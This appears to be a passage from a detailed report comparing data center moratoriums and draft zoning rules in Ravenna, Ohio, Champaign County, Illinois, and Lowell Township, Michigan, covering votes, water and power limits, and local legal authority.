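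At the April 10 meeting, a volunteer named Sam Schultz asked residents to help with a petition to amend the Ohio constitution. The amendment would ban new data centers larger than 25 MW. Development Docket describes it as requiring state review of larger projects, but Schultz and Nickoloff describe a ban.

Organizers needed about 413,000 signatures by July to get the amendment on the November ballot, according to Weekly Villager. They planned to collect them in all 88 counties, partly with volunteers they trained at sessions like one at the library. They were still collecting signatures in mid-May, and it is unclear whether they reached the total in time.

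Hollingsworth supported the amendment and called it a compromise, because it would stop the largest projects, which can use hundreds or thousands of megawatts, and still allow smaller ones. It would have banned a 32 MW data center on Harner's land but not a 24 MW one, so Ravenna would still have needed its own rules on where smaller data centers could go and how much noise they could make.

### What the study has produced

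The ordinance assigned the study to the Planning Commission. Seven weeks later, on June 8, the council's planning committee was still discussing whether to refer the matter to the commission, according to the council's minutes. Laudato presented a list of topics, including definitions, utility demand, emergency response and economic effects. She said the committee had to hold the discussion to support the moratorium, and that the discussion was not meant to encourage development.

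Most of the argument that evening was about whom to listen to. Kairis wanted to invite Team NEO, a regional economic development group, to present the possible benefits of data centers, because he thought rules based on both sides would be easier to defend in court. Laudato, Michael and Moskun feared that residents would take the invitation as support for data centers. Marovich thought traditional data centers provided legitimate services, and he was more concerned about the energy and land that large AI facilities use.

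At the July council meeting, Dirk Remley, a resident, said he thought the discussion was leaning toward a complete ban. He asked the council to extend the moratorium while it worked with Portage County or others on full impact studies. Christina West replied that the committee had recommended a pause, not a ban. Laudato said Team NEO might be biased. Michael wanted to hear about all the possible harms before considering any benefits, according to Ravenna City Council's minutes.

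Kairis had the better legal argument. A study that examines the benefits only after it has finished examining the harms will look to a judge like a search for reasons to say no. Michael's distrust of the industry is understandable, but the council could have heard from Team NEO and an independent critic on the same evening.

The council has made more progress on legal advice. In July, Laudato brought the committee a proposal from Kairis to hire Bricker Graydon, a law firm with experience in data center regulation, for $8,000. Michael asked whether the township could share the cost, but according to Ravenna City Council's minutes, the firm could not represent both governments on the same matter. The Committee of the Whole backed the contract a week later, and the council approved it on August 3.

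The $8,000 won't pay for much research. It covers legal advice and a workshop, part of which is general training on subjects such as public records and open meetings. The city has not announced any engineering study of its water system or of noise at the General Electric site, although Finney said in April that he would like to stand outside a small data center and listen.

The planning committee's August 10 agenda did not include data centers. At that meeting, resident Cheryl Wood urged the city to stop making isolated changes to its zoning code and rewrite the whole code to match the new comprehensive plan, according to Ravenna City Council's minutes. Two weeks later, the council was due to discuss topics for the law firm's workshop, the last of 13 items on the agenda for Ravenna City Council's *Committee of the Whole Meeting* (2026). Four months into the pause, the council was still planning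 the workshop and had no draft rules to consider.

The moratorium runs until April 20, 2027. Ravenna has more room for delay than Carver because its ordinance allows an extension just to finish the study. The ordinance may limit how long an extension can last. Avon, west of Cleveland, caps extensions at six months, according to *Ohio Moratoria*, an inventory of the state's moratoriums.

Ravenna's experience with self-storage buildings suggests that the council may use that option. The city imposed two moratoriums on them, and in April some council members seemed to prefer limiting or banning new ones over extending the moratorium again. In August, with the second moratorium about to expire, the council adopted permanent rules instead, passing them on first reading with an emergency clause to avoid a gap. New self-storage buildings are now a conditional use in the industrial district, so the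 Planning Commission reviews each one.

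## Champaign County, Illinois: nine months or twelve

The county board of Champaign County, in east-central Illinois, passed a moratorium on large data centers on April 23, 2026, after a dispute that was mostly about whether it should last nine months or twelve. A company had asked about putting a data center on roughly 300 acres near the city of Champaign, but officials would not name it.

### The unnamed company

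John Hall, the county's planning and zoning director, described a serious proposal in the Rising Road area west of the city, according to CU-CitizenAccess' *Champaign County put brakes on “mystery” data centers* (2026). He would name the company only if it applied, because the name was not public information until then. He had not signed a non-disclosure agreement. Andrew Rehn, who directs climate policy at the environmental group Prairie Rivers Network and sits on the county's data center task force, said nobody had given the task force any names either.

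Ann-Marie Shapiro, a resident, complained to the board on April 23 that its members stood between their constituents and an "anonymous or mysterious person or persons". The secrecy made it hard for residents to judge how urgent a pause was, though Hall had a reasonable point, since many inquiries never become applications. Officials' accounts of the interest in the county also don't quite match. Emily Rodriguez, the board's vice chair and task force chair, said in the summer that a data center builder had only wanted "to get a sense of Champaign County", according to CU-CitizenAccess' *Champaign County seeking legal counsel to regulate data centers* (2026).

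The names of some interested companies came out in the fall. Board chair Jennifer Locke said that she and other members had met Clean Cloud Energy, which scouts data center sites, in December 2025. She took the meeting as a "warning", according to IPM Newsroom's *Champaign County residents share concerns about data centers* (2026). In October, *Data center companies have approached Champaign County for projects in Sidney, Tolono* (Bottar, 2026) named two more. ABEI Energy, a Spanish power producer, had contacted the county in May 2025 about land outside Tolono, and the Denver developer Nodiac had asked about a site near Sidney four months into the pause. Neither had applied, and Hall said he didn't know how serious they were. It is still unclear whether any of the three companies made the 300-acre inquiry.

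### From the first committee vote to the zoning hearing

Unlike Carver and Ravenna, Champaign County already covered data centers in its zoning ordinance, as a special use that the Zoning Board of Appeals could approve. The county wanted stricter rules for large data centers and wanted the elected county board to decide whether to approve them.

On February 5 the county board's Environment and Land Use Committee considered three proposals: new standards for "big" data centers, a task force to refine them, and a 12-month moratorium while that work went on. The committee put off the standards until June, recommended the task force and authorized a public hearing on the moratorium, according to Campo and Hall's *Case 196-AT-26 Preliminary Memorandum* (2026). The full board voted unanimously on February 19 to create the task force.

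The moratorium took 11 weeks to adopt, compared with ten days in Ravenna, because the county wrote it as a text amendment to the zoning ordinance. That required a newspaper notice, notice to municipalities, a hearing before the Zoning Board of Appeals, a committee recommendation and a vote of the full board. The Champaign County Board minutes for February 5 record a worry that a developer might apply in the meantime. But the pause is harder to challenge on procedural grounds because the county followed the zoning steps that Bommarito warns councils not to skip.

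The county postponed the hearing, which was originally due on March 12. A packet of letters for the zoning board is dated March 19 (Champaign County, 2026), so the hearing probably took place that evening. Dozens of residents spoke in favor of a pause, according to IPM Newsroom's *Champaign County takes first step towards a one-year data center moratorium* (2026). Rehn said two data centers planned near Joliet, southwest of Chicago, would be 1,800 MW each, more than ten times larger than any operating in Illinois. He said he was not against data centers "inherently" but wanted constraints on what they could do.

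Several union leaders sent letters opposing any one-year pause. Jordan Mueller of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers Local 601 wrote that it would jeopardize "thousands of high-quality jobs" and millions in tax revenue. The zoning board recommended the moratorium anyway.

### The cut to nine months

Five of the committee's seven members attended its April 9 meeting. Kevin Sage, president of the East Central Illinois Building and Construction Trades Council, spoke against the moratorium and asked for six months instead of twelve. Maggie Bruns, who runs Prairie Rivers Network, told the committee that it should not let big technology companies' urgency set its agenda.

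Rodriguez, who two weeks later led the effort to restore twelve months, moved to cut the pause to six months, which she thought of as a check-in. Nobody seconded the motion, according to Champaign County Board's *Environment and Land Use Committee Minutes* (2026). Hall told the members that the county would need at least eight months under its normal procedures. He added that if the county rushed, municipalities might file protests, which Illinois municipalities with zoning can do against any change to the county's zoning text.

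John Farney, a Republican who wanted the tax revenue from a data center and disliked putting the issue off, then proposed nine months, or 270 days. Locke, who thought nine months was possible but six was not, seconded the motion. It passed 4-1. Aaron Esry voted no because he doubted the permanent rules could get through the zoning board, the committee and the full board in time, and because the county could always end a longer pause early. The committee then unanimously recommended the nine-month version.

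Mahomet Daily's *Champaign County Board Places Yearlong Halt on Large Data Centers* reports that the cut was also meant to signal that the county remained open to investment.

### The two votes on April 23

More than 100 people came to the board meeting in Urbana, and public comment ran for nearly two hours. The Champaign County Board's *Resume of Minutes of Regular Meeting of the County Board* (2026) lists 22 speakers on data centers. Nine asked for a twelve-month moratorium, and three, all representing building trades, asked for nine months. The other ten opposed data centers, but the minutes don't record their views on how long the pause should last.

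Rodriguez moved to change the moratorium's length from nine months back to twelve. Her amendment passed 12-3, with Cagle, Farney and Wiggs voting no. The board then passed the amended moratorium 15-0.

Seven of the board's 22 members were absent, including Esry, the only committee member who had voted to keep twelve months. The other four members at the April 9 committee meeting had supported nine. Three of them (Rodriguez, Locke and committee chair Eric Thorsland) switched to twelve, which suggests that the crowd and two more weeks of argument had some effect.

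### What the pause covers

The moratorium applies to new data centers with at least 10,000 square feet of processing area on unincorporated land, which is outside any city or village and zoned by the county. The county won't approve applications during the moratorium, and the text as proposed also puts pending applications on hold. Developers can still propose smaller data centers.

The floor-area threshold exempts small data centers, unlike the moratorium in Ravenna, where even a small backup center has to wait. Hall said in February that the three commercial data centers in Champaign and Rantoul had no more than 2,000 square feet each. But AI equipment can draw a lot of power in a small space, and the moratorium has no megawatt threshold. A developer could in theory avoid the pause by fitting a powerful center into 9,000 square feet, although nobody is known to have tried.

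The proposed moratorium has a narrow stated purpose, to give the board time to study how large data centers affect "the quality and safety of groundwater resources". That statement does not mention electricity, noise or farmland. County staff took some of the wording from a state moratorium on carbon dioxide pipelines, which may explain the focus on groundwater. Groundwater was also a strong basis for the pause because the county's land use plan already commits it to protecting the Mahomet Aquifer, an underground water source that many local communities depend on.

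The county's moratorium does not apply inside cities and villages, where the most advanced talks took place. Officials in the village of Mahomet discussed a data center with Clean Cloud Energy until early October 2026, when they ended the talks after residents objected, according to Bottar (2026), in *Mahomet ends talks with data center developer after community backlash*. The moratorium would not have stopped that project, and it might not stop one on the 300 acres either. CU-CitizenAccess first placed the site near southwest Champaign and later in the southwest section of the city itself. If the land is inside the city, or the city annexes it, the city's rules apply.

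### The argument over three months

Rodriguez changed her mind mainly because of staff capacity. She told the board that staff could not finish in nine months and that this weighed on her "quite a bit", according to IPM Newsroom's *Champaign County Board approves 1-year data center moratorium* (2026). Hall had said it would take at least eight months, so nine months left almost no time for delays from a canceled meeting or a protest from a city.

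Rehn argued that choosing twelve months had little downside, because the moratorium would end as soon as the county adopted its new rules. Hall had told the committee the same thing, though the board would have to write the early end into the measure that adopts the rules.

Several residents wanted to wait for the state legislature, which was considering a data center bill called the POWER Act. This was a weaker reason to prefer twelve months to nine, since the spring session would end within weeks, well before either pause expired. The reason became stronger when the bill stalled, because its next chance of passing is in January 2027 and a 270-day pause would have run out around January 18.

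Amy Young, an Urbana resident on the task force, argued for twelve months on legal grounds. "Twelve months of due diligence is our legal insurance policy," she said. She was right that carefully researched rules are easier to defend in court, but the length of the pause does not provide that protection. A year is also about as long as the pause could last before courts became more skeptical.

By April 23, leaders of the building trades supported a nine-month pause. In March they had opposed any year-long pause, and on April 9 they had asked for six months. Krissy Webber, business manager of Roofers Local 97, said that nine months gave the board time to bring in expertise and write protections. "At some point, more time doesn't mean better policy," she added. Sage, who is also on the task force, responded to the complaint that data centers create mostly temporary jobs. He said that every construction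 job is temporary and that he had never had a permanent one as a pipefitter.

Webber's point about deadlines has some merit. The county told the task force to make recommendations within three months of its first meeting, according to Champaign County's *Data Center Activities Task Force* (2026). The task force first met on March 23 and was still revising its draft in late August. A shorter moratorium might have made it work faster, but Hall's eight-month minimum depended mostly on hearings and notice periods that the task force could not shorten.

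The county's record on carbon dioxide storage also supports the longer pause. The committee began work on a moratorium for underground storage in October 2024, and the permanent rules did not reach a zoning board hearing until August 2026, according to Prairie Rivers Network. The data center rules were still in draft in mid-October, so a nine-month pause would almost certainly have expired too early or needed an extension.

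### What the task force has drafted

The task force has seats for the building trades, the Farm Bureau, the county's economic development corporation, Prairie Rivers Network, two residents and three board members. It had met seven times by mid-August. Its model was Aurora, a Chicago suburb that had long approved data centers as warehouses before adopting strict rules in March 2026, after a 180-day moratorium. Aurora's mayor, John Laesch, joined the May 4 meeting by video. The June meetings covered water and energy, and the July 13 meeting covered noise, generators and distances from neighbors.

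The draft in Champaign County Board's *Data Center Activities Task Force* (2026), the packet for an August 31 meeting, runs to 34 pages. It defines a big data center as one with at least 10,000 square feet of processing area or a power rating of at least 24 MW, which would close the gap in the moratorium. Hall's proposal in January had set the power threshold at 10 MW. The main limits are:

- **Approval:** a special use permit from the county board instead of the Zoning Board of Appeals.
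- **Distance:** at least 1,000 feet from the nearest main building on a neighbor's land, or 1,500 feet for chillers on a roof. The neighbor can waive this.
- **Cooling:** closed-loop systems only, with total water use of no more than 0.2 liters per kilowatt-hour of electricity that the computing equipment uses.
- **Generators:** none on roofs, testing only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., and federal Tier 4 emission standards.
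- **Power:** renewable generation or battery storage on the scale described below, and no nuclear reactors on site.
- **Checks after construction:** a noise study and a vibration study after each phase. The developer pays $60,000 toward each study up front.

The water limit is set per kilowatt-hour used by the computing equipment, so a larger data center may use more water. If the equipment ran at 100 MW around the clock, it would use 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day, and the limit would allow 480,000 liters of water, or about 127,000 gallons.

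A developer can satisfy the renewable energy rule without building any renewable capacity, by installing batteries that could supply half of the data center's peak demand for 15 minutes. For a 100 MW center, that means 12.5 megawatt-hours of storage. The other options are to build renewable capacity on site equal to half of peak demand, or to split that amount between the site and projects in Champaign or neighboring counties.

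This may be a deliberate compromise. In June, Hall relayed a view he had heard at the Farm Bureau that requiring developers to bring their own clean energy would put more solar arrays on the best farmland. But 15-minute batteries help the grid through an emergency and don't add generation, which was what Rehn wanted. The draft also sets no maximum lot size for a data center on the county's best farmland and no general limit on height or total power, so the board would have to limit a project's size through the permit.

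The task force had not agreed on a noise limit. One version would apply the state's existing noise regulations. Another has a placeholder of 45 decibels, with the method of averaging still undecided. The task force left noise and vibration off the August 31 agenda while it consulted experts.

Other parts of the draft were unfinished. It would allow big data centers in one agricultural district, a business district and a light industrial district, but the one-page public summary lists two agricultural districts and no business district. The section on a complaint hotline still refers to building a solar farm, wording left over from the rules that staff had adapted.

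### Why officials say they cannot ban data centers

"We do not have the legal authority to ban data centers," Rodriguez told the August 31 meeting, according to IPM Newsroom's *Champaign County officials say they can’t ban data centers* (2026). Illinois gives some local governments, including Aurora, home rule, which generally lets them make their own laws unless the state forbids them. Champaign County does not have home rule, so it has only the powers that state law grants, and officials read state law as giving them no power to prohibit a legitimate business.

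Michelle Jett, the county's director of administration, said in May that the county could use Aurora's ordinance as a framework but had no authority to require large parts of it. For example, Aurora can fine a data center $1,000 to $5,000 a day for each violation, while the county is limited to $500 and needs a court to impose it. Jett said large data centers would not take some dollar amounts seriously.

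In June the task force was waiting for written advice from the State's Attorney's Office about what else the county could enforce, and Rodriguez said it would be inappropriate to guess. Her August statement was much firmer, but it does not show what the lawyers had concluded. Prairie Rivers Network has good reason to want strong restrictions, but it also warned in *Next Champaign County Data Center Task Force Meeting Needs Your Input* (2026) that a developer could sue over a ban.

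The board cannot ban data centers, but under the draft it would decide on each special use permit and could refuse a project that did not meet the standards. Most of its power would come from these decisions, because a $500 fine would give it little power over a data center that is already running.

### What residents objected to

Dozens of people attended on August 31, and many thought the draft was too weak. Gabriella DalSanto, a University of Illinois student, said it had "gaping holes" for corporations to exploit. Amanda Pankau of Prairie Rivers Network questioned the draft's instruction that developers keep harm to wildlife to "a sustainable level of mortality". She asked what that level was and what information the county would use to decide, and she suggested requiring each applicant to submit a habitat plan.

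That standard would be hard to enforce because, unlike the water limit, it sets no number that both sides can check. A developer could call almost any number of dead birds sustainable, and a board that wanted to refuse a permit would have no figure to cite.

Other complaints were about the process. Residents at the July meeting wanted to know where data centers might go, but the draft identified possible locations only by zoning district. Antonia Herbstreit helped start a residents' group after attending a task force meeting where members listened to public comments in silence, according to IPM Newsroom's *Champaign County group rallying against data centers hosts second information session*. Local boards commonly listen in silence, but after the secrecy about the 300 acres, it was bound to frustrate people.

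### The resolution against tax breaks

On October 13 board members unanimously backed a resolution against tax breaks for hyperscale data centers. The resolution makes it county policy "to not negotiate any property tax abatement agreement", payment in lieu of taxes or other concession for such a project, according to IPM Newsroom's *Champaign County Board passes resolution prohibiting tax breaks for data centers* (2026). The text comes from that day's agenda for the Committee of the Whole, so a formal board vote may have followed.

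Farney spoke for the resolution and urged towns and townships to "steal" its language. This was consistent with his position in April, when he wanted a shorter pause because a data center would bring in tax revenue. An abatement would reduce that revenue. IPM Newsroom reported that he told the meeting a company with such a great idea should be able to pay for it without the county's help.

The resolution affects only the county's share of a property tax bill, and cities, villages and other taxing bodies can still negotiate their own deals. A later board could also reverse the policy. According to the resolution, no company had contacted the board about a hyperscale center, which is hard to reconcile with Locke's account of meeting Clean Cloud Energy. The explanation may be that the company was only scouting.

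### The state's tax credits and the POWER Act

Illinois has its own tax breaks for data centers, which the county's resolution does not change. From 2019 through 2024, the state's program included 27 data centers with nearly $1 billion in estimated tax benefits, CU-CitizenAccess reported. Governor JB Pritzker proposed a two-year pause on approving new credits in his February 2026 State of the State address. CU-CitizenAccess also describes the program as already paused, but the proposal alone did not change the law, and it is unclear whether the pause took effect.

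The POWER Act would impose requirements that the county cannot. Data centers would have to pay for the energy they use and contribute to a fund that helps consumers with utility bills. Utilities would need rules to keep existing customers from subsidizing data centers, and hyperscale centers would face state water and environmental standards. Rodriguez said in the summer that the county would have a hard time enforcing requirements like these on its own. The draft ordinance asks an applicant for an independent report on whether a project would raise electric rates, but it does not make the developer cover any increase.

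The bill has missed two chances to pass. It failed to advance before the spring session ended, and negotiators kept talking over the summer. In October Pritzker expected a bill to be ready for the fall veto session, a short sitting when lawmakers reconsider vetoed bills and can take up other business. The House majority leader thought early January was more likely, according to Talamonti's *House leader ‘hoping’ to pass data center bill in January* (2026).

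*Data center inaction* (Doughterty, 2026) reported on December 2 that the talks broke down during the veto session. State senator Ram Villivalam is sponsoring both the POWER Act and a narrower bill that environmental groups call "skinny", so lawmakers could pass a weaker law than county officials have been hoping for. *Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall* (Gopal, 2026) describes the January lame-duck session, held before newly elected legislators take office, as the last chance to pass the bill.

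### The time left before April 2027

The county's moratorium expires in April 2027. It took effect when the board passed it, which suggests a date of April 23, though IPM Newsroom reports mid-April. The task force was still working on its draft in mid-October, and no vote to adopt it had been reported by early December.

After the task force finishes, the rules must go to the Environment and Land Use Committee, the Zoning Board of Appeals and then the full board. The moratorium took 11 weeks to go through the formal process, and Hall expects the permanent rules to spend an extra month with the committee. On that schedule, the committee would have to start by about early January. The board will also have to finish without two of the people who guided the moratorium through, since Thorsland retired in May and Locke planned to leave in November.

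If the county misses the deadline, developers can apply for large data centers under the old rules. Hall anticipated in a January memo that the moratorium might need an extension. An extension would probably also take months, because the county handled one for its carbon storage pause as a zoning amendment that had to go before the zoning board.

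## Lowell Township, Michigan: a pause proposed in April and rejected in May

On May 18, 2026, the board of Lowell Charter Township, near Grand Rapids, voted 5-2 against a six-month moratorium on data centers. The township had a more pressing reason for a pause than Carver, Ravenna or Champaign County. Microsoft wanted to build a hyperscale campus on a specific site there, and residents had been asking for a moratorium since January.

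### Covenant Business Park

The land is Covenant Business Park, 237 acres beside Interstate 96. The township has about 6,500 residents, according to *Microsoft Revealed As Controversial Data Center Developer In Michigan Township* (Sen, 2026). It had been preparing the park for industry with the neighboring City of Lowell, and the two governments approved a cooperation agreement in 2024, according to *Covenant Business Park of Lowell Charter Township* (The Right Place, 2024). The Right Place, the Grand Rapids area's economic development organization, pitched the park to manufacturers and technology companies when less than 1.66 percent of the area's industrial space was vacant. The township had therefore already decided that the land would be developed, and the dispute was over whether a data center belonged there.

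Under the agreement, the township controls planning and zoning, and the city levies the taxes. The city expected an investment of $500 million to $1 billion and a tax rate of 15.7 mills, with 9.7 going to the city and 6 to the township, according to FOX 17, a West Michigan television station. A mill is one dollar of tax on every $1,000 of taxable value, and Michigan taxes property on no more than half its market value. A campus worth $1 billion would bring the city and township at most about $7.9 million a year, including $3 million for the township, and the amount would fall as the equipment aged.

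The other financial question was who would pay to expand the city's water plant, which supplies the township. The city says it must double the plant's capacity, from 1.5 million to 3 million gallons a day, whether or not anyone builds a data center. Township Supervisor Jerry Hale put the cost at $10 million, according to FOX 17's *'We don't have answers'*. A development agreement could pass that cost to the data center. Without one, water customers would pay, and Hale said he was "really concerned about that".

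The developer made a preliminary estimate that the data center would use about 30,000 gallons a day, or 1 percent of the expanded capacity. Hale called that figure "a little fuzzy". The city and township planned to cap the data center's share at one-sixth of the expanded capacity, or 500,000 gallons a day. That is nearly 17 times the estimate, so the cap would have done little to hold the developer to it.

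### The December hearing and the suspended application

The developer, Franklin Partners, had applied for rezoning on behalf of a company it would not name. The park was zoned as a planned unit development, a category for land developed under a single plan. The opponents' petition, *No Lowell Data Center*, describes the request as a change from that category to Light Industrial. The change would also have made data centers a permitted light industrial use.

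The township's planning commission scheduled a public hearing for December 8, 2025, but more people came than the 121 the township hall can hold. The fire marshal raised safety concerns, and the commission's chair, David Simmonds, moved to adjourn before anyone had testified. Greg Forbes, a resident, told FOX 17 that asking half the audience to leave so the other half could hear was "a non-starter".

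The commission planned to try again on January 12 at Lowell High School, but that hearing never took place. City Manager Mike Burns had said he saw no sign of trouble supplying water, but in mid-December the city suspended its part in the project until the unnamed company said how much water and wastewater service it wanted. Days later the township also put the rezoning on hold. Franklin Partners had asked for "an indefinite suspension of the application and its approval process", according to WGVU's *Lowell Township data center application paused indefinitely pending more information* (2025).

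Hale was frustrated with the developer. "We have not been able to get them to commit to anything," he told FOX 17. He wanted firm figures on water, a traffic study, an account of the environmental effects and the name of the company.

Microsoft (2026) identified itself in a letter to the township dated January 2, 2026, and wrote that it was considering buying land there, including the business park. It said it had asked the seller to pause the rezoning so it could meet residents first, and that it did not yet know what the project would look like or when construction would start. The township thanked Microsoft for coming forward and invited it to board meetings, according to FOX 17's *Microsoft behind proposed Lowell Township data center project, company confirms*.

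Microsoft described the delay as more of a courtesy than Hale did, but their accounts are compatible. Either way, the project was on hold only because the applicant wanted it to be, and Franklin Partners could restart the process at any time by writing to the township.

### The open house

Hundreds of people came to a township board meeting at the high school later in January, although the data center was not on the agenda. Several complained about secrecy. One resident asked why the township couldn't attract stores or factories where local people could work. Another asked her neighbors to "give it a chance," saying the township would otherwise have no money, and the audience booed her, according to FOX 17's *Proposed Lowell Microsoft data center sparks heated debate at township board meeting*.

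At Microsoft's open house on March 5, visitors walked between display boards and talked to staff, according to the company's *Lowell Charter Township public meeting recap* (2026). On the boards, Microsoft (2026) promised to pay electric rates high enough to cover its costs, to replenish more water than it used and to pay for any pipes or pumps it needed. It also promised not to ask local governments for lower property tax rates. It said that, apart from some water used during construction and testing, its newest data centers use water mainly for drinking, washing and restrooms.

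These were company-wide policies, and nothing on the boards bound Microsoft to them in Lowell. The boards also did not list the campus's power demand in megawatts, the number residents would most need to judge its effect on the grid.

Consumers Energy, the electric utility, made stronger claims about data centers than Microsoft did. Lauren Snyder, a senior vice president at the utility, said reliability would improve "because they are here" and "rates will go down", according to FOX 17's *Lowell neighbors speak with Microsoft, Consumers Energy about proposed data center*. The event doesn't seem to have won many people over. Jim Turner, a resident who started out neutral, said the more he learned, the more he opposed the project. Sarah Snoeyink found it hard to hear the answers or ask follow-up questions in the crowded room.

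### The first reading on April 20

The board held the first reading of the moratorium on April 20, according to WOOD Radio's *Lowell Township planners to consider Microsoft rezoning request* (2026). Ravenna passed its own moratorium the same night, but Lowell's board did not vote. Hale said the proposal would return for a second reading at the next meeting, on May 18.

Residents filled the high school's performing arts center and asked the board to halt Microsoft's project and any similar one. Betsy Lopez-Wagner, a founder of Residents United for a Healthy Lowell, said a moratorium would let officials "research and design appropriate zoning", according to WGVU's *Lowell Township weighs six-month moratorium on Microsoft data center development*. But she also said at the meeting that the data center had "no home here in Lowell, nor in the Great Lakes region", according to FOX 17's *Neighbors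 push for moratorium on data centers in Lowell Township*.

The second remark weakened the first, because in court the board would have had to defend the pause as time to plan.

### The 5-2 vote on May 18

Clerk Monica Burtt and Treasurer Ronda Benedict voted for the moratorium. Hale and the board's four trustees (Mark Anderson, Carlton Blough, William Thompson and Andy Vander Ziel) voted against it.

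Burtt said six months would give the planning commission and the board time to write a zoning ordinance that took account of half a year of public concerns, according to WGVU's *Tensions boil as West Michigan township rejects pause on Microsoft data center*. Most speakers agreed with her. Jessica Mazarka offered to help assemble a committee of experts and asked board members whether they wanted to be known as "the township that fought back".

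Vander Ziel said the township should be deliberate about every step, including whether to pass a moratorium. According to Michigan Public's *Why one Michigan township just rejected data centers* (2026), he said he was "not a subject matter expert" and wanted to bring in people who were. An online petition, *Recall the Lowell Township Trustees Who Voted Against the Data Center Moratorium* (2026), calls this self-defeating, because a moratorium is a tool for slowing down. That criticism is fair, since a pause would have given the board any time it needed to consult experts. The petition also claims that Blough admitted to not fully understanding the issues before he voted no, but it is a campaign page and its version of his remarks may be unkind.

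A better argument against the moratorium was that the township did not need one. Microsoft could not build unless the board approved a rezoning, and the board could wait for its new rules before voting. But the planning commission would meanwhile have to review a very large project without any data center standards. If the board then refused the rezoning, it would have no ordinance to cite in court.

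When the motion failed, people booed and shouted for a recall, an election to remove officials before their terms end. Marjorie Steele, who leads a statewide group that opposes data centers, told the board that the last time she had seen members show such disregard for constituents, voters had recalled all of them.

### The state grant and the ordinance committee

The board took a second contested vote that night, on a grant agreement with Michigan's Strategic Site Readiness Program, which pays to prepare land for industry. The agreement passed 4-3, according to Hoodline's *Lowell Data Center Showdown* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of reporting by the news site MLive. The summary puts the state money for the park at $17.5 million. WGVU confirms that the agreement passed and that it covers water and sewer upgrades, but doesn't give the vote count.

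If the 4-3 count is right, at least one member who voted against the moratorium also voted against the grant, so the board was less united behind development than the 5-2 vote suggests.

The grant was for the business park, not Microsoft, and a factory would also need sewers. Supporters said it could attract large employers. Skeptics pointed to the state's attempt to recover about $23.7 million from a battery plant developer whose project had stalled. Another reason to hesitate was that Microsoft had told residents in March it would pay for water infrastructure its data center required. If the state built those pipes first, taxpayers would cover a cost the company had offered to pay.

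At Blough's suggestion, the board also created a working group to draft a data center ordinance. The group would have two board members, two planning commissioners and at least three private citizens. The township would do the work usually done during a moratorium, but Microsoft could continue with its application in the meantime.

### Microsoft's return in June

Microsoft did so within three weeks. According to WOOD Radio, its revised request combined a conditional rezoning of several parcels with a text amendment that would make data centers a permitted use in the Light Industrial district. In a conditional rezoning, the applicant offers limits or promises that become binding if the township accepts them, but Michigan law does not let the township demand them.

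Microsoft offered to forgo property tax abatements, pay its "fair share" for electricity and infrastructure upgrades, and use water-efficient designs. The first promise is easy to enforce because the township would know if the company asked for an abatement. The other two would need specific figures to be enforceable. The text amendment also posed a risk because it would cover later applicants that had made no such promises.

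The planning commission took up the request on June 8 at a meeting that lasted nearly six and a half hours. Microsoft spoke for almost an hour and the public for about three, according to FOX 17. The plan now included five data center buildings, a substation and an office building, and the company would develop them over about ten years. Microsoft said the campus would not raise neighbors' electric bills. Nicole Ronda, a resident, didn't believe the company's assurances about water and said Microsoft was coming to Michigan to get it.

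Ryan Bennett, business manager of a plumbers and pipefitters union, thought Microsoft had become more open with its data. He wanted local workers to get the construction jobs if the township approved the project. He lives in Twin Lake, outside the township, so opponents could say he would get the work without living next to the data center.

The commission made no decision and by June was moving slowly even without a moratorium. It scheduled workshops with Microsoft on June 22 and with Consumers Energy on July 27, and expected Microsoft at its regular meeting on July 13.

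Microsoft still had not disclosed how much power the campus would use. Baxtel's *Microsoft*, an entry in a commercial data center database, describes a 2025 agreement with Consumers Energy for up to 1,000 MW that might be spread over several Microsoft sites in West Michigan. The agreement therefore doesn't establish how much power the Lowell campus would use.

### Dorr Township's moratorium

Microsoft already owned two other sites in the region. It bought more than 300 acres in Gaines Township, south of Grand Rapids, in 2024 and held an open house there two days before the one in Lowell, according to WOOD Radio's *Microsoft updates residents in Gaines Township about data center plans* (2026). The other site is 272 acres in Dorr Township, farther south.

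Dorr adopted a moratorium, and Microsoft said it "stands in full support of this measure" because it wanted any data center, "including our own", to be developed responsibly, FOX 17 reported. In its statements about Lowell in April and May, Microsoft neither supported nor opposed a pause.

Microsoft could be generous in Dorr because it owned the land, planned data centers years in advance and would have needed the township's goodwill in any case. In Lowell, it had not yet bought the business park, so a delay could have affected the purchase, although the company had itself asked for a delay in December. Dorr's experience is still evidence that a short moratorium does not necessarily drive Microsoft away, which would have been useful to any Lowell trustee who feared losing the project.

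Despite the moratorium, residents unhappy about the data center tried twice to start a recall petition against Dorr's supervisor, Jeff Miling. Officials rejected the wording both times, according to Stevens (2026), in *Efforts to Recall Dorr Twp. Supervisor Over Microsoft Data Center Stifled*. Stevens describes the project as a $48 million data center, but that is very little for a hyperscale campus on 272 acres, so the figure may be the price of the land.

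### What Michigan law lets a township do

Municipal lawyer Christopher Patterson told Michigan Public that a Michigan township using its zoning powers to pause data centers must be able to show that the length of the pause is reasonable, given the time and research needed to write the rules. Lowell's proposed six months was fairly cautious. Lansing chose the same length in July, according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026), while several townships have chosen a year.

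Marengo Township, in southern Michigan, passed a typical one-year moratorium in February. Its *Ordinance Establishing Data Center Moratorium* (2026) halts the "permitting, consideration, approval, location, construction, and/or installation" of data centers. The text allows an extension by resolution rather than by another ordinance, and such an extension might not hold up in court.

According to Public Media Network's *Comstock Township Planning Commission Advances Data Center and Solar Ordinance Work* (2026), staff in Comstock Township, near Kalamazoo, told the planning commission in November that the commission must work in good faith during the one-year pause. Comstock had no applications and was working from sample ordinances. Solon Township, north of Grand Rapids, was on its fifth draft by June, and its moratorium was close to expiring.

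Michigan bars townships from excluding a land use that has a demonstrated need and a suitable location, which may limit what a township can refuse once a pause ends. Saline Township's board voted 4-1 against the rezoning for the OpenAI and Oracle campus, and the developers and landowners sued, claiming exclusionary zoning. The township soon settled because its lawyers considered the case unwinnable, according to Bridge Michigan, a nonprofit news site. The clerk, who had cast the only vote for the rezoning, said the board put as many protections as it could into the settlement, since the alternative was the developers "going around us and doing whatever".

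The lawyers' opinion was not a court ruling, and the developers might have struggled to prove a demonstrated need. But a small township would have had to pay for a long case to find out, and might have lost the protections it could get by settling. Without a data center ordinance, it also could not easily answer the claim that it excluded data centers. Lowell was in a similar position when Microsoft's request came back in June.

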